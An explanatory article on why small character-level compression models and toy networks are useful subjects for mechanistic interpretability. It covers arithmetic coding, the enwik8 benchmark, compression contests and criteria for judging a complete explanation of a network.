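# Small text-compression models and other toy networks as tests of whether a trained network can be fully understood

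## How text prediction, compression and small neural networks fit together

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in steps that a person can follow and check. Some researchers in this field ask whether anyone can completely explain even a single network, if it is small enough. A toy model is a network that researchers have deliberately made small, or trained on an artificial task, so that they can study all of it. Some toy models do one algorithmic task, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Others learn from real text. A small compression model, for example, predicts the next character or byte, and its score is the number of bits it needs to encode the text.

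### Why a predictor is a compressor

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next symbol at every position in a text. A compression program can use these probabilities to shrink a file by giving likely symbols short codes and unlikely ones long codes. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best possible code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol with probability p. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015.

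A disk can't store 0.015 of a bit. Arithmetic coding, a method from 1976, gets around this by encoding the whole message as one number between 0 and 1. The coder divides that interval into slices, one for each possible symbol, each sized in proportion to the symbol's probability. It keeps the slice for the symbol that actually occurs, divides that slice using the model's next set of probabilities, and repeats this until the message ends. Then it writes just enough binary digits to identify a number inside the final interval.

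*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a three-letter alphabet: A, I and X. The model first gives A a probability of 0.45. The first letter is A, so the interval shrinks to 0–0.45. After an A, the model gives 0.2 to A, 0.6 to I and 0.2 to X. (The paper's appendix prints 0.3 for I, but its intervals only work with 0.6.) The next letter is I, whose slice runs from 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 to 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36.

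Suppose the message stops at "AI". The remaining interval, 0.09–0.36, has width 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, and −log₂ 0.27 is 1.89 bits, with 1.15 from the A and 0.74 from the I. Binary fractions that begin 0.001 all lie between 0.125 and 0.25, inside the interval, so the three digits 001 encode the message. Two digits are too few, because no quarter of the line from 0 to 1 fits inside the interval. Delétang and colleagues encode the longer message "AIXI", which narrows the interval to 0.322–0.341, corresponding to 5.7 bits. Their code, 0101010, is seven bits long, compared with 32 bits for the four letters stored as ordinary text.

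Because the interval widths multiply, the bit counts of the individual characters add. Rounding at the end adds less than two bits to a message of any length, so the compressed size of a hundred-million-character file is effectively the sum of −log₂ p over all its characters.

To decode the number, a second machine needs the same model. It runs the model, draws the same slices, and checks at each step which slice the number falls in. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Alice, who trains a network and sends Bob only the compressed data, which he cannot read without the network. Compression contests therefore count the decompressor's size in each entry's score, but the scores researchers quote for neural networks usually leave out the size of the weights.

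Training a language model also minimises −log p, which is then called cross-entropy loss, so training a network to predict the next character already trains it for compression. The only difference is the unit. Training code normally uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. Karpathy's *microgpt*, a 200-line program from February 2026, trains a tiny network on 32,000 first names. The network's loss starts near 3.3 nats, the same as guessing uniformly among 27 symbols, and ends near 2.37. In bits, the loss falls from about 4.8 per character to 3.4.

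Bits per character convert directly into file sizes. The usual benchmark is enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of an English Wikipedia dump. At 1.0 bit per character, it compresses to 100 million bits, or 12.5 MB. *Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, last updated March 2026) lists the everyday compressor gzip at 36,445,248 bytes on this file and the smallest result, from a program called cmix, at 14,623,723 bytes. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) reports that a neural network reached 1.67 bits per character on text held back from training, and 1.33 when it could keep adjusting its weights as it processed the text.

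| Predictor | Bits per character | Nats per character | 100 million bytes become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds on each of the 205 byte values in enwik8 | 7.68 | 5.32 | 96.0 MB |
| gzip | 2.92 | 2.02 | 36.4 MB |
| Graves's network, weights fixed | 1.67 | 1.16 | 20.9 MB |
| Graves's network, still learning | 1.33 | 0.92 | 16.6 MB |
| cmix v21 | 1.17 | 0.81 | 14.6 MB |
| Round figure for comparison | 1.00 | 0.69 | 12.5 MB |

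The rows are only roughly comparable. Mahoney's figures cover the whole file, whereas Graves measured only the last 4 million bytes, and his sizes above assume the same rate throughout. Graves's lower figure is the fairer comparison with a compressor, since programs like cmix also adapt to the text as they go.

### What enwik8 holds

The dump dates from 3 March 2006 and is raw XML, so a good part of it is not English prose. Graves prints an extract in which the article on albedo (how much light a surface reflects) follows its title, an identification number, a timestamp and the name or address of the last editor, all wrapped in tags. The article itself is full of percentages and temperatures, with equals signs marking the headings and double square brackets marking the links. Elsewhere there are web addresses, bulleted lists, and names in Arabic, Chinese and other scripts. Each character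 in those scripts takes several bytes, so "bits per character" on enwik8 strictly means bits per byte, though most of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably.

Links are an especially informative part of the data because a Wikipedia link's visible text can differ from the title of the page it points to. *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019) gives examples such as "chlorinated", which links to the page on chlorine, and "End Ordovician", which links to the page on the Ordovician–Silurian extinction events. A network that predicts such links well has learned something about word formation or geology because this reduces the number of bits needed to encode the text.

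Some of this text is far easier to predict than the rest. Once a tag has begun, its remaining characters are nearly certain, while the first letter of a new sentence is hard to predict. The average of 1.67 bits per character therefore includes many characters that take almost no bits and some that take many.

The standard practice is to split the file by position. *HyperNetworks* (2016) uses the first 90 million characters for training, the next 5 million to decide when to stop training, and the last 5 million for the final score. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) uses the same split, and *Efficient Language Modeling for Low-Resource Settings with Hybrid RNN-Transformer Architectures* (2025) still describes it as the common one. Graves trained on 96 million bytes and validated on the remaining 4 million, with no separate test portion. Difficulty varies so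 much across the file that a small gap between Graves's scores and later ones means little.

### Three kinds of network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Most of the calculation consists of multiplying a list of numbers (a vector) by a table of weights (a matrix). Simple nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero, separate the multiplications. Without these steps, the whole calculation would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Each entry of an intermediate vector is called a unit or neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

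A recurrent network reads text one symbol at a time and keeps a running state. At step t it computes

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ stands for the current character, hₜ₋₁ is the state left over from the previous step, W, U and b are weights, and tanh squeezes each entry to between −1 and 1. Everything the network can use from earlier text has to pass through h. In practice a plain recurrent network loses information quickly, because each step overwrites the state.

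The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a better memory. Each unit has a cell whose value c changes by the rule

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

Here gₜ is a candidate new value, and f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. If f stays at 1 and i at 0, the cell keeps its value indefinitely. With f at 0.99, about 37% of the value remains after 100 characters. With f at 0.5, almost none remains after 20 characters. A third gate controls how much of the cell's value reaches the rest of the network.

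Graves's network was an LSTM with seven layers of 700 cells and about 21.3 million weights. When it generated text, it correctly closed quotation marks, parentheses and even nested XML tags. A short window of recent characters doesn't help with this, because the text inside a pair of brackets doesn't show that a bracket is open. Some of the 4,900 cells must keep track of this. The rest of this subject consists of work such as finding those cells and working out what sets and clears them.

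A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a separate vector for each position in the text instead of a running state. It has two kinds of layer, and both read from this vector and add their results back to it, which is why the vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At the current position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from that position and each earlier one. Better matches get larger weights, and the head adds the weighted average of these positions' value vectors to the stream at the current position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that one product of weight matrices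 governs which positions a head attends to and another governs what it copies from them, so a researcher can study each alone.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original size. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for each possible next symbol, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

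Karpathy's network has all of these parts and is small enough to count by hand. Its alphabet has 27 symbols, the letters a to z plus a marker for the start and end of a name. Each vector has 16 entries, and the longest input is 16 symbols. The network has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer.

- A table with a vector for each symbol: 27 × 16 = 432 weights
- A table with a vector for each position: 16 × 16 = 256
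- Query, key, value and output matrices for attention: 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024
- The MLP, which expands 16 entries to 64 and shrinks them back: 2 × 16 × 64 = 2,048
- The final scoring matrix: 27 × 16 = 432

That comes to 4,192 parameters. GPT-2, by Karpathy's count, had 1.6 billion.

### Visible weights, unknown mechanism

All 4,192 numbers would fit on a few sheets of paper, and the program that uses them is public. Anyone patient enough could compute the network's prediction for the letter after "emm" with a pocket calculator, but they still wouldn't know why the network gives one letter a higher probability than another. Elhage and colleagues compare this to having a compiled program without its source code. The machine instructions are all there, and the task is to recover something a person could have written.

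Researchers hope to recover the mechanism, the steps by which the weights turn an input into an output. In the simplest case, they can read it directly from the weights. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no attention or MLP layers, which leaves only the table of symbol vectors and the scoring matrix. Multiplying the two gives a grid with a row for each current symbol and a column for each next symbol. The best such a network can do is approximate how often each symbol follows any given symbol. With 27 symbols, the grid has 729 entries, which together fully explain what the network computes.

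Real networks have more parts, and most of the field's vocabulary describes ways of dividing them up. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts that carries out one behaviour, such as closing brackets. Elhage and colleagues also use the word more narrowly, for the pair of matrix products that determine which positions an attention head reads from and what it copies. To find a circuit, researchers rely heavily on ablation, in which they remove a part, or replace its activity with an average or random value, and see which predictions get worse. If removing one head worsens predictions of closing brackets but not of other characters, that head is a good candidate for the bracket circuit.

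A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance "inside a link". Often the feature is a direction in the network's activity, meaning a particular combination of many entries. This is expected in the residual stream, because rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the predictions exactly the same. There is therefore no mathematical reason for features to line up with the stream's individual entries. There is such a reason for neurons inside an MLP layer, because the activation function acts on each one separately, but researchers disagree about whether individual neurons are meaningful. The common view is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata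 argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that most neurons make sense as they are.

People can easily mistake knowing what a network does for knowing how it does it. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave the 17,253 raw weights of a game-playing network to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which identified the game as Breakout without using any tools. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, replied that the inputs came with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that each first-layer weight belonged to one square of the board. Three lines of Python that measure the size of those weights produce a picture that makes several of the games recognisable. Goedecke seems right about this particular test. Identifying the game as Breakout also doesn't explain how the network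 selects a move to the left.

### Why begin small, and why text is different

The reasons for studying small networks are mostly practical. They have fewer parts to ablate, an experiment takes minutes, and a researcher can check an explanation against every case instead of a chosen few. Elhage and colleagues studied networks with at most two layers, while GPT-3, the large model of the day when they began, had 96. They also left out the MLP layers because they had had much less success in understanding those.

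Even small models have been hard to understand. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a transformer with a single layer. It reports that even after researchers have found sensible features, the weights can show strong connections between features that never occur together in real text, so a large weight may mean nothing.

Small networks can also learn a lot about text. Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 200,000 parameters on enwik8 and used it to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of the same Wikipedia dump. It reduced the file to 30.9% of its original size, about 2.5 bits per byte, compared with 32.3% for gzip.

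Predicting text also differs from the algorithmic tasks given to toy networks in having no known rule or best score. Someone who trains a network to add numbers and keep the remainder knows the rule in advance, can write it in one line, and can look for it in the weights. They also know that a perfect network would get every answer right, with a loss of essentially zero. Text follows grammar in part, but much of it is plain fact. For example, "Barack" makes "Obama" likely, a pair that Elhage and colleagues use to illustrate what no general rule accounts for. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on Wikipedia, because some of the uncertainty is in the text itself. A model's average loss is that unknown minimum plus a penalty for its own errors, and only the total can be measured.

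The smallest entry for the Wikipedia file enwik8 on Mahoney's benchmark is 14.9 million bytes, including the decompressor, even after people have spent twenty years trying to compress the file as far as they can. A small network captures only part of the information in that file, but an accurate account of how it predicts Wikipedia will probably still include a long list of particular facts as well as any general rules it uses.

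## Choosing a network and a dataset to study

The length of that list of facts depends on the network and the text it learned from. Researchers mostly choose among five kinds of network.

| Candidate | Number of weights | What it learns | What a researcher might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic toys | Under 1,000 to a few hundred thousand | One exact rule | The algorithm that training arrived at |
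| Character models of enwik8 or text8 | About 200,000 to tens of millions | Spelling, markup, common phrases, some facts | Units that track brackets, words or links |
| Contest models | About 20 million to 200 million | As much of a fixed text as possible | Which tricks lower the loss |
| TinyStories models with one to four layers | About 1 million to 33 million | Simple English stories | How names and events carry over between sentences |
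| Small general language models | Around 100 million | Web text of all kinds | Mechanisms that larger models may share |

Toy networks that do algorithmic tasks, such as adding numbers or picking the second-largest number from a short list, are the easiest to check. But they contain no facts about the world, so a method that works on them may fail on text.

Character models are the simplest networks that learn from real text. Besides enwik8, researchers often use text8, a cleaned version of the same Wikipedia text that contains only the 26 lower-case letters and the space. The cleaning removes tags, brackets and capital letters, so a network trained on text8 lacks some of the behaviours that are easiest to find. For example, it can't have a unit that tracks open brackets. Enwik8 is probably the better choice for a first study, even though its markup makes it messier.

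Most other language models read tokens, which are common chunks of text such as words or parts of words. Tokens need many more weights than bytes do, which matters in a small network. Storing a vector of 64 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would take 3.2 million weights, compared with 13,120 for the 205 byte values in enwik8.

TinyStories, a dataset that Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li released in 2023, consists of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using words a small child would know. After training on it, a one-layer model with about 21 million weights writes mostly grammatical sentences but doesn't keep the story coherent. In one sample, a boy called Caleb is eating an onion in a garden when Caleb appears again, with a magical lake. A two-layer model's story about a lazy bear and a kind bird nearly makes sense. These models are therefore good for studying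 what a second layer adds, although simple rules about neighbouring words may explain much of what the one-layer model does.

General models such as the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights in 12 layers, are closest to the systems people use, but they are far too big for anyone to check every part by hand.

### The two Wikipedia contests

Compression contests look like a good place to find networks that predict Wikipedia well. The two main contests now use enwik9, the billion-byte version of enwik8.

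In the Large Text Compression Benchmark, Mahoney ranks programs by the size of the compressed file plus a zip archive of the decompressor. There is no prize money, and entrants can use powerful hardware. The *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* require the decompressor to work without a network connection but allow its author to tune it to this one file, even if it then fails on every other. As of March 2026, the leader is Fabrice Bellard's NNCP at 107,261,318 bytes, or 0.86 bits per byte. Byron Knoll's cmix is second at 108,244,767 bytes. NNCP took 67 hours to compress the file with a GPU, while cmix took 173 hours and used 31 GB of memory.

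The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter started in 2006, has stricter limits. The Hutter Prize rules allow 10 GB of memory, 100 GB of disk and no GPU. A program may run for 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on a standard speed test. One of the test laptops scores about 1,427 on a single core, which gives 49 hours. The total size S includes both the compressor and an archive that unpacks itself. With L as the previous record, the award in euros is

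500,000 × (L − S) / L

and an entry has to improve on the record by at least 1% to win anything.

As of April 2026, the record in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* table is 110,793,128 bytes. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with the program fx2-cmix. The next winner will need fewer than 109,685,197 bytes. Mahoney's ranking lists fx2-cmix at 110,351,665 bytes because it doesn't count the compressor. NNCP and cmix both achieve smaller sizes, but neither fits within the prize's hardware limits.

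Progress has been slow. When the prize still used enwik8, the best total fell from 1.466 bits per character in March 2006 to 1.225 in November 2017, a 16% improvement.

### Why the winners are hard to study

In cmix, many predictors each estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1, and a small network combines their estimates. Most of the predictors come from other compressors, according to Knoll's page on the program, *cmix*. *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (Bellard, 2019) says the leading compressors of the time also used neural networks mostly to mix the output of hand-coded models.

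In its simplest form, the mixing works like this. If predictor i gives probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the combined probability is

p = σ( Σ wᵢ ln( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ) )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum back into a probability. Suppose one predictor gives 0.9 with weight 0.7 and another gives 0.6 with weight 0.5. The sum is 0.7 × 2.197 + 0.5 × 0.405 = 1.74, and the result is 0.85. Once the program knows the real bit, it raises the weights of the predictors that did well. cmix uses three layers of such weights, plus an LSTM that works on whole bytes.

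A researcher could explain this mixing formula in an afternoon, but most of cmix's information about Wikipedia is in the predictors and the statistics they collect as they run. The LSTM seems to have added little at first, since Mahoney's total for cmix fell by only 1.0% when Knoll included one in version 12, in 2016. The record holder, *fx2-cmix*, depends even more on human work. Its description lists hand-built language processing, a transform for Wikipedia's format and a new order for the articles. Fraser (2026) says in *The Hutter Prize* that nobody knows whether such programs win by learning syntax, meaning or just formatting.

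NNCP is a single transformer, but it never stops training. It begins with untrained weights, encodes a batch of symbols, and takes a training step before the next batch. The decoder starts from the same weights and repeats every step, so the compressed file doesn't need to contain any weights. In *NNCP v2* (Bellard, 2021), after every 500,000 symbols, the program also retrains on the last 10 million, so it trains on most of the text about 20 times.

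So no single set of weights produced NNCP's score. A researcher could save the final weights, but they didn't produce the predictions for the earlier text. Repeating the run also takes care, because Bellard can guarantee identical results only on identical hardware and software.

These networks are also not small. The smaller version of NNCP v2 has 56 million weights. At the 16-bit precision it computes with, they take up 112 MB, while enwik8 itself is 100 MB, so a compressed file that included the weights would be bigger than the original. The larger version has 187 million weights, or 374 MB, but it improves the result on enwik8 only from 1.25 to 1.20 bits per byte.

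Very small networks can compress text poorly. *StateSMix* combines a small network, which trains as it compresses, with counts of short sequences. It compresses the first megabyte of enwik8 to 2.12 bits per byte, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary compressor xz. On the whole file, however, it reaches 2.13, compared with 1.99 for xz. xz copies repeated strings, so it benefits from more text to copy from, while the small network hardly improves.

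Knoll's lstm-compress, lower down Mahoney's ranking, is a better example. It compresses enwik8 to 20,318,653 bytes, or 1.63 bits per character, using only 9 MB of memory, which can hold at most about 2.3 million four-byte weights. It trains while compressing, so someone would have to train and freeze a similar network before studying it, and the frozen version would score worse. Still, the result suggests that a network with one or two million weights can learn a good deal about Wikipedia.

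### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, which ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, comes closer to what an interpretability researcher needs, because every entry includes trained weights. The weights and training code together had to fit into 16 MB, and training could take up to ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The score was bits per byte on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages, so it isn't comparable with scores on enwik8.

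OpenAI's baseline, a nine-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, scored 1.2244. The best score by the deadline was 1.058. OpenAI also accepted an entry from 1 May, which the benchmark-tracking site CodeSOTA lists at 1.0565, 13.7% below the baseline.

About a fifth of that improvement came from changing the measurement. The baseline's evaluation cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the first tokens in each block had almost no context. An early entrant moved a window through the text 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token 960 tokens of context. This lowered the score by 0.032 without any change to the model. Researchers comparing two small models therefore need to check first that both were evaluated the same way.

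Differences in vocabulary also make models harder to compare. Many later entries used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which raised the average token length from 2.4 bytes to 3.7. Loss per token equals bits per byte times bytes per token times ln 2, so it is 2.04 nats for the baseline and 2.71 for a model that scores 1.058 bits per byte with the larger vocabulary. The second model compresses better but has a higher loss per token because each of its tokens covers more text.

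Entrants also quantized the weights, which means storing them with less precision. A six-bit weight takes 0.75 bytes, so 16 MB holds about 21 million of them. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) calculate in *Parameter Golf* that going from eight bits to six freed about 4 MB, which entrants used for two more layers and wider MLPs.

Quantization by itself does little harm to readability, since a weight with 64 possible values is no harder to read than one with 65,536. However, a popular method called GPTQ picks rounded values that keep a layer's output accurate, so some weights shift to cancel rounding errors in others, and a researcher could mistake those shifts for something the network learned. Lower precision can also mean more weights to explain, because more of them fit within the limit. One entry allowed only −1, 0 and 1, which takes 1.58 bits per weight, and fitted 73.7 million weights.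 It scored 1.157.

BigramHash, another common trick, gives the network a table of vectors for pairs of adjacent tokens. With 1,024 tokens there are 1,048,576 possible pairs, but one entry's table had only 10,240 rows. A fixed formula, the hash, assigns each pair to a row, so about 100 possible pairs share each row, and a researcher can't tell which of them its vector is for. The table is otherwise easy to read, and a study without a 16 MB limit could give every pair its own row.

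Test-time training raises the same problem as NNCP. In the version OpenAI describes, the model predicts a chunk of a document, the program records the score, and then the model trains on that chunk. Its weights are reset before the next document. CodeSOTA's *Test-Time Training + Muon* contrasts this with ordinary entries, whose weights stay frozen after training. The reset helps because every document starts from the same weights. A researcher can also switch off the extra training and measure how much it improved the score.

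### Which tricks mattered

Paudel and Sheshappanavar published their analysis in July 2026. They collected 2,037 submissions, found usable scores for 1,430, and searched the descriptions for keywords matching 84 techniques. For each technique, they subtracted the average score of the submissions that used it from the average of those that didn't.

This comparison favours whatever came late, because late entries already included most of the earlier improvements. So they repeated it with only the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10. Nearly every advantage shrank to about zero or turned slightly negative. The largest exception was n-gram backoff, which looks up what usually followed the last few symbols and uses a shorter sequence when the longer one is too rare. These entries mixed the two predictions:

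P = λ P(network) + (1 − λ) P(counts)

The advantage of n-gram backoff fell from 0.180 to 0.080 bits per byte (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.10). The authors conclude that backoff helped even already strong submissions.

I̶t is hard to believe the size of that gain.

Every submission in the second comparison scored below 1.10, so if the n-gram users did 0.080 better on average, their average was below 1.02. OpenAI never accepted a score below 1.0565. Most of the apparent gain must therefore come from self-reported scores that OpenAI didn't accept. Paudel and Sheshappanavar warn that most of the scores they used are self-reported, and they left out 48 below 0.9 because they suspected test data had leaked into the models. The top accepted entry uses n-grams, but it beat the next one by only 0.001, and the two differ in other ways.

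Kevin Clark's entry, submitted on 1 April, is more useful for someone choosing a network to explain. Clark removed test-time training, the hash table and two other additions, and used a larger vocabulary and wider MLP layers instead. CodeSOTA lists the result at 1.0979, better than the previous best of 1.1063. Later entries beat that score, but this one shows that a fairly plain network can be competitive.

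### Does it matter that small models are far from modern AI?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* that the prize has become disconnected from modern AI. The prize counts the decompressor's size as part of the compressed size, which stops people from cheating by hiding data in the program but also rules out large models. Suppose a model is 1 TB larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits on each byte of text. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the model has to compress 800 TB of text to make up for its extra size, and the prize uses only 1 GB.

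The figures in Tsai (2026) fit this argument. Language models can compress enwik9 to 8.5% of its size if the size of the model isn't counted, but their best result with the model included is around 18%. The compressor cmix reaches 10.8% with its decompressor included. Gwern would rather have entrants predict future edits to Wikipedia with a fixed amount of computing power, and would give them the current champion's predictions to build on.

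This is a convincing argument about how to encourage better AI, but it doesn't show that small models are poor subjects for study. A network can be explained even if it isn't useful, and a researcher who trains a character model doesn't have to count the size of its weights against it. Counting them might even have helped, if it had pushed entrants towards compact networks in which every weight was needed. Instead, entrants avoided the penalty by submitting almost no trained weights. *cmix-obias*, a Hutter Prize submission from August 2026, does include a pretrained network, but that network takes up 23,002 bytes, enough for about 11,500 weights, and only corrects the predictions of the much larger mixture.

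Gwern also argues that predicting a fixed encyclopedia mostly tests local patterns in the text. Fraser similarly argues that a deep grasp of meaning would add more to the model's size than it would save in the compressed text. If so, a small model of Wikipedia may contain very little of what people most want to understand in large models, such as reasoning or planning. It is still a reasonable place to study spelling, bracket matching, copying and the storage of simple facts.

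### A selection procedure

The researcher should choose the dataset first, because it determines which behaviours there are to find in the network. enwik8 suits questions about memory and markup, text8 suits spelling, and TinyStories suits grammar and simple plots. The researcher should use a fixed copy of the file and set aside the test portion before training anything. Mahoney's *About the Test Data* gives checksums for enwik8, which two groups can use to confirm that they have the same 100 million bytes.

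To choose the network's size, it makes sense to train several networks, for example with one, two and four layers and vectors of 64, 128 and 256 numbers, and study the smallest that reliably shows the behaviour in question. That network should also clearly beat a predictor that only counts short sequences, because otherwise the counts may be all there is to explain.

The architecture should be as plain as possible, with ordinary layers, full-precision weights, no shared hash rows, and no training after the weights are frozen. An LSTM is a good choice for studying how a network keeps track of an open bracket. A transformer with both attention and MLP layers is better if the researcher hopes to learn something about large language models. The researcher can add contest tricks later, one at a time, and measure again after each.

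One trained network isn't enough, because a different random seed (the number that sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data) may lead to a different mechanism. Many of the top Parameter Golf entries report an average over three seeds, which may be enough to compare scores but is weak evidence about mechanisms. If half of all training runs produce a certain mechanism, three runs will all produce it one time in eight, and five runs one time in 32. Five runs seem a sensible minimum for a small network.

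During training, the researcher should save:

- the code, settings, seed and order of the data, along with the hardware and software versions
- the weights at regular intervals, and more often early on, when the loss falls fastest
- the number of bits the network needs for each held-out character, since an average can hide a sudden improvement on brackets or links
- the score of a counts-only predictor on the same characters

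Saving many copies of a small network takes little storage. One million four-byte weights take 4 MB, so 200 saved copies from each of five runs take 4 GB. The same number of copies of a network with 56 million weights would take 224 GB.

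## Deciding what a complete explanation must achieve

Before taking the frozen network apart, a researcher has to decide what would count as explaining it. Researchers have not agreed on a standard. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still argue for standardised evaluation and propose judging claims on five dimensions. The tests researchers use range from very lenient to very strict, and a wrong explanation can pass most of them.

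### Naming what the parts respond to

The most lenient test requires only labels. A researcher collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, looks for what they have in common, and writes a label such as "inside a link". The label passes if it also fits new examples.

Researchers studying large models usually train a second network to re-express a layer's activity as a short list of active features, then label those features instead of the neurons. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested such networks on five families of language models by replacing words with synonyms. For one network trained on GPT-2, only about 11 of the 20 strongest features remained after a single word was replaced, averaged over the layers, and about five remained after another model rephrased the whole sentence. The second network does not account for all of the change,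 because GPT-2's own prediction of the next word changed after 21% of the one-word replacements.

Even correct labels for each part of a network leave out how the parts work together. Someone who knows that one neuron responds to open brackets and another to capital letters still doesn't know what the network does when both are active.

### Removing everything outside the circuit

Ablation is stricter because the circuit has to produce the behaviour by itself. However, every way of replacing the activity of the network's other parts has a weakness. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) point out in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that zeros may be values the network never met in training, while averages and samples cover only the cases someone drew.

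Their toy example shows how the wrong circuit can pass. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components that each output one bit. The network's answer is 1 if an odd number of components output 1, and it always equals x₂. Component 1 outputs x₂. Components 2 and 3 both output x₁, so they cancel, and removing both together doesn't change the answer. But a researcher who keeps only these three components and then removes them one at a time would conclude that the circuit needs all three, because each removal makes the answer wrong for some inputs.

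Component 4 outputs 1 when the two inputs differ, so components 2 and 4 together also produce x₂. Component 1 alone and this pair have no part in common, yet each passes the test perfectly.

Hadad and colleagues use automatic verifiers to check circuits in image models over whole continuous regions of inputs, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do something similar for attention. Such checks matter less for a character model, because its input can't change by a tiny amount. For text, the bigger limitation is that ablation identifies which parts matter but not what they compute.

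### Loss recovered

Researchers often summarise these experiments as the share of the loss that the explanation recovers:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_explanation) / (L_baseline − L_model)

In an invented example, a small compression model scores 1.3 bits per character on enwik8. It scores 5.0 with all its parts set to their average activity, and 1.5 with only the explained parts intact. The loss recovered is (5.0 − 1.5) / (5.0 − 1.3), or about 95%.

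A gap of 0.2 bits per character is still large. Over 100 million characters, it adds 2.5 MB to a compressed file of 16.25 MB, nearly as much as eleven years of Hutter Prize entries on enwik8 saved. An explanation with this average gap could also miss a whole behaviour. It could match the model on 98% of characters and need ten extra bits on each of the rest, perhaps the ones inside links.

The score also depends heavily on the baseline. Apart from the 7.68 bits for equal odds, these figures are invented too:

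| Baseline | Baseline's bits | Explanation's bits | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds on 205 byte values | 7.68 | 1.5 | 97% |
| Every part set to its average | 5.0 | 1.5 | 95% |
| Every part set to zero | 9.0 | 1.7 | 95% |
| A predictor that only counts short sequences | 2.0 | 1.5 | 71% |

In the third row, the researcher also set the unexplained parts to zero instead of their averages, which raises the explanation's loss to 1.7. The score barely changes because zeros make the baseline network give high probability to wrong predictions, so almost anything improves on it. For text, the counting predictor is the least misleading baseline, and it is best to report the raw bits as well.

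A perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because any unrelated network that happened to reach 1.3 bits would also recover 100% of the loss while explaining nothing about the model. The researcher should therefore also compare the explanation's probabilities with the model's, character by character.

### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test claims about what each part of a network computes. If a head only computes whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, its outputs on any two strings with the same result should be interchangeable. The researchers make every such swap allowed under the explanation, replace the outputs of parts considered unimportant with outputs from random inputs, and measure the loss.

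They tried this on a transformer with three layers of two heads each, which classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or not. It was right on 99.99% of random strings. In their explanation, the network makes two checks. Two heads compare the totals of opening and closing brackets. A third head checks that, reading from the right, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. The string ")(" passes the first check but fails the second.

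Redwood's researchers measured loss recovered from a baseline with shuffled labels, where the network's loss was 4.30 nats. That baseline is very easy to beat. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57 nats. The last column below recalculates the results with that constant guess as the baseline.

| Explanation | Loss in nats | Recovered, from shuffled labels | Recovered, from a constant guess |
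|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare totals, one makes the running check | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| The first two also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 47% |
| Adds how the heads obtain this information | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The most detailed explanation scored 72%, yet it predicted the labels with a higher loss than a constant guess that ignores the brackets. The researchers argue that swapping leaves the network as confident as before, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and that rescaling its confidence would probably bring the loss below that of the constant guess. They may well be right, but a reader who saw only "72%" would have badly overestimated the explanation.

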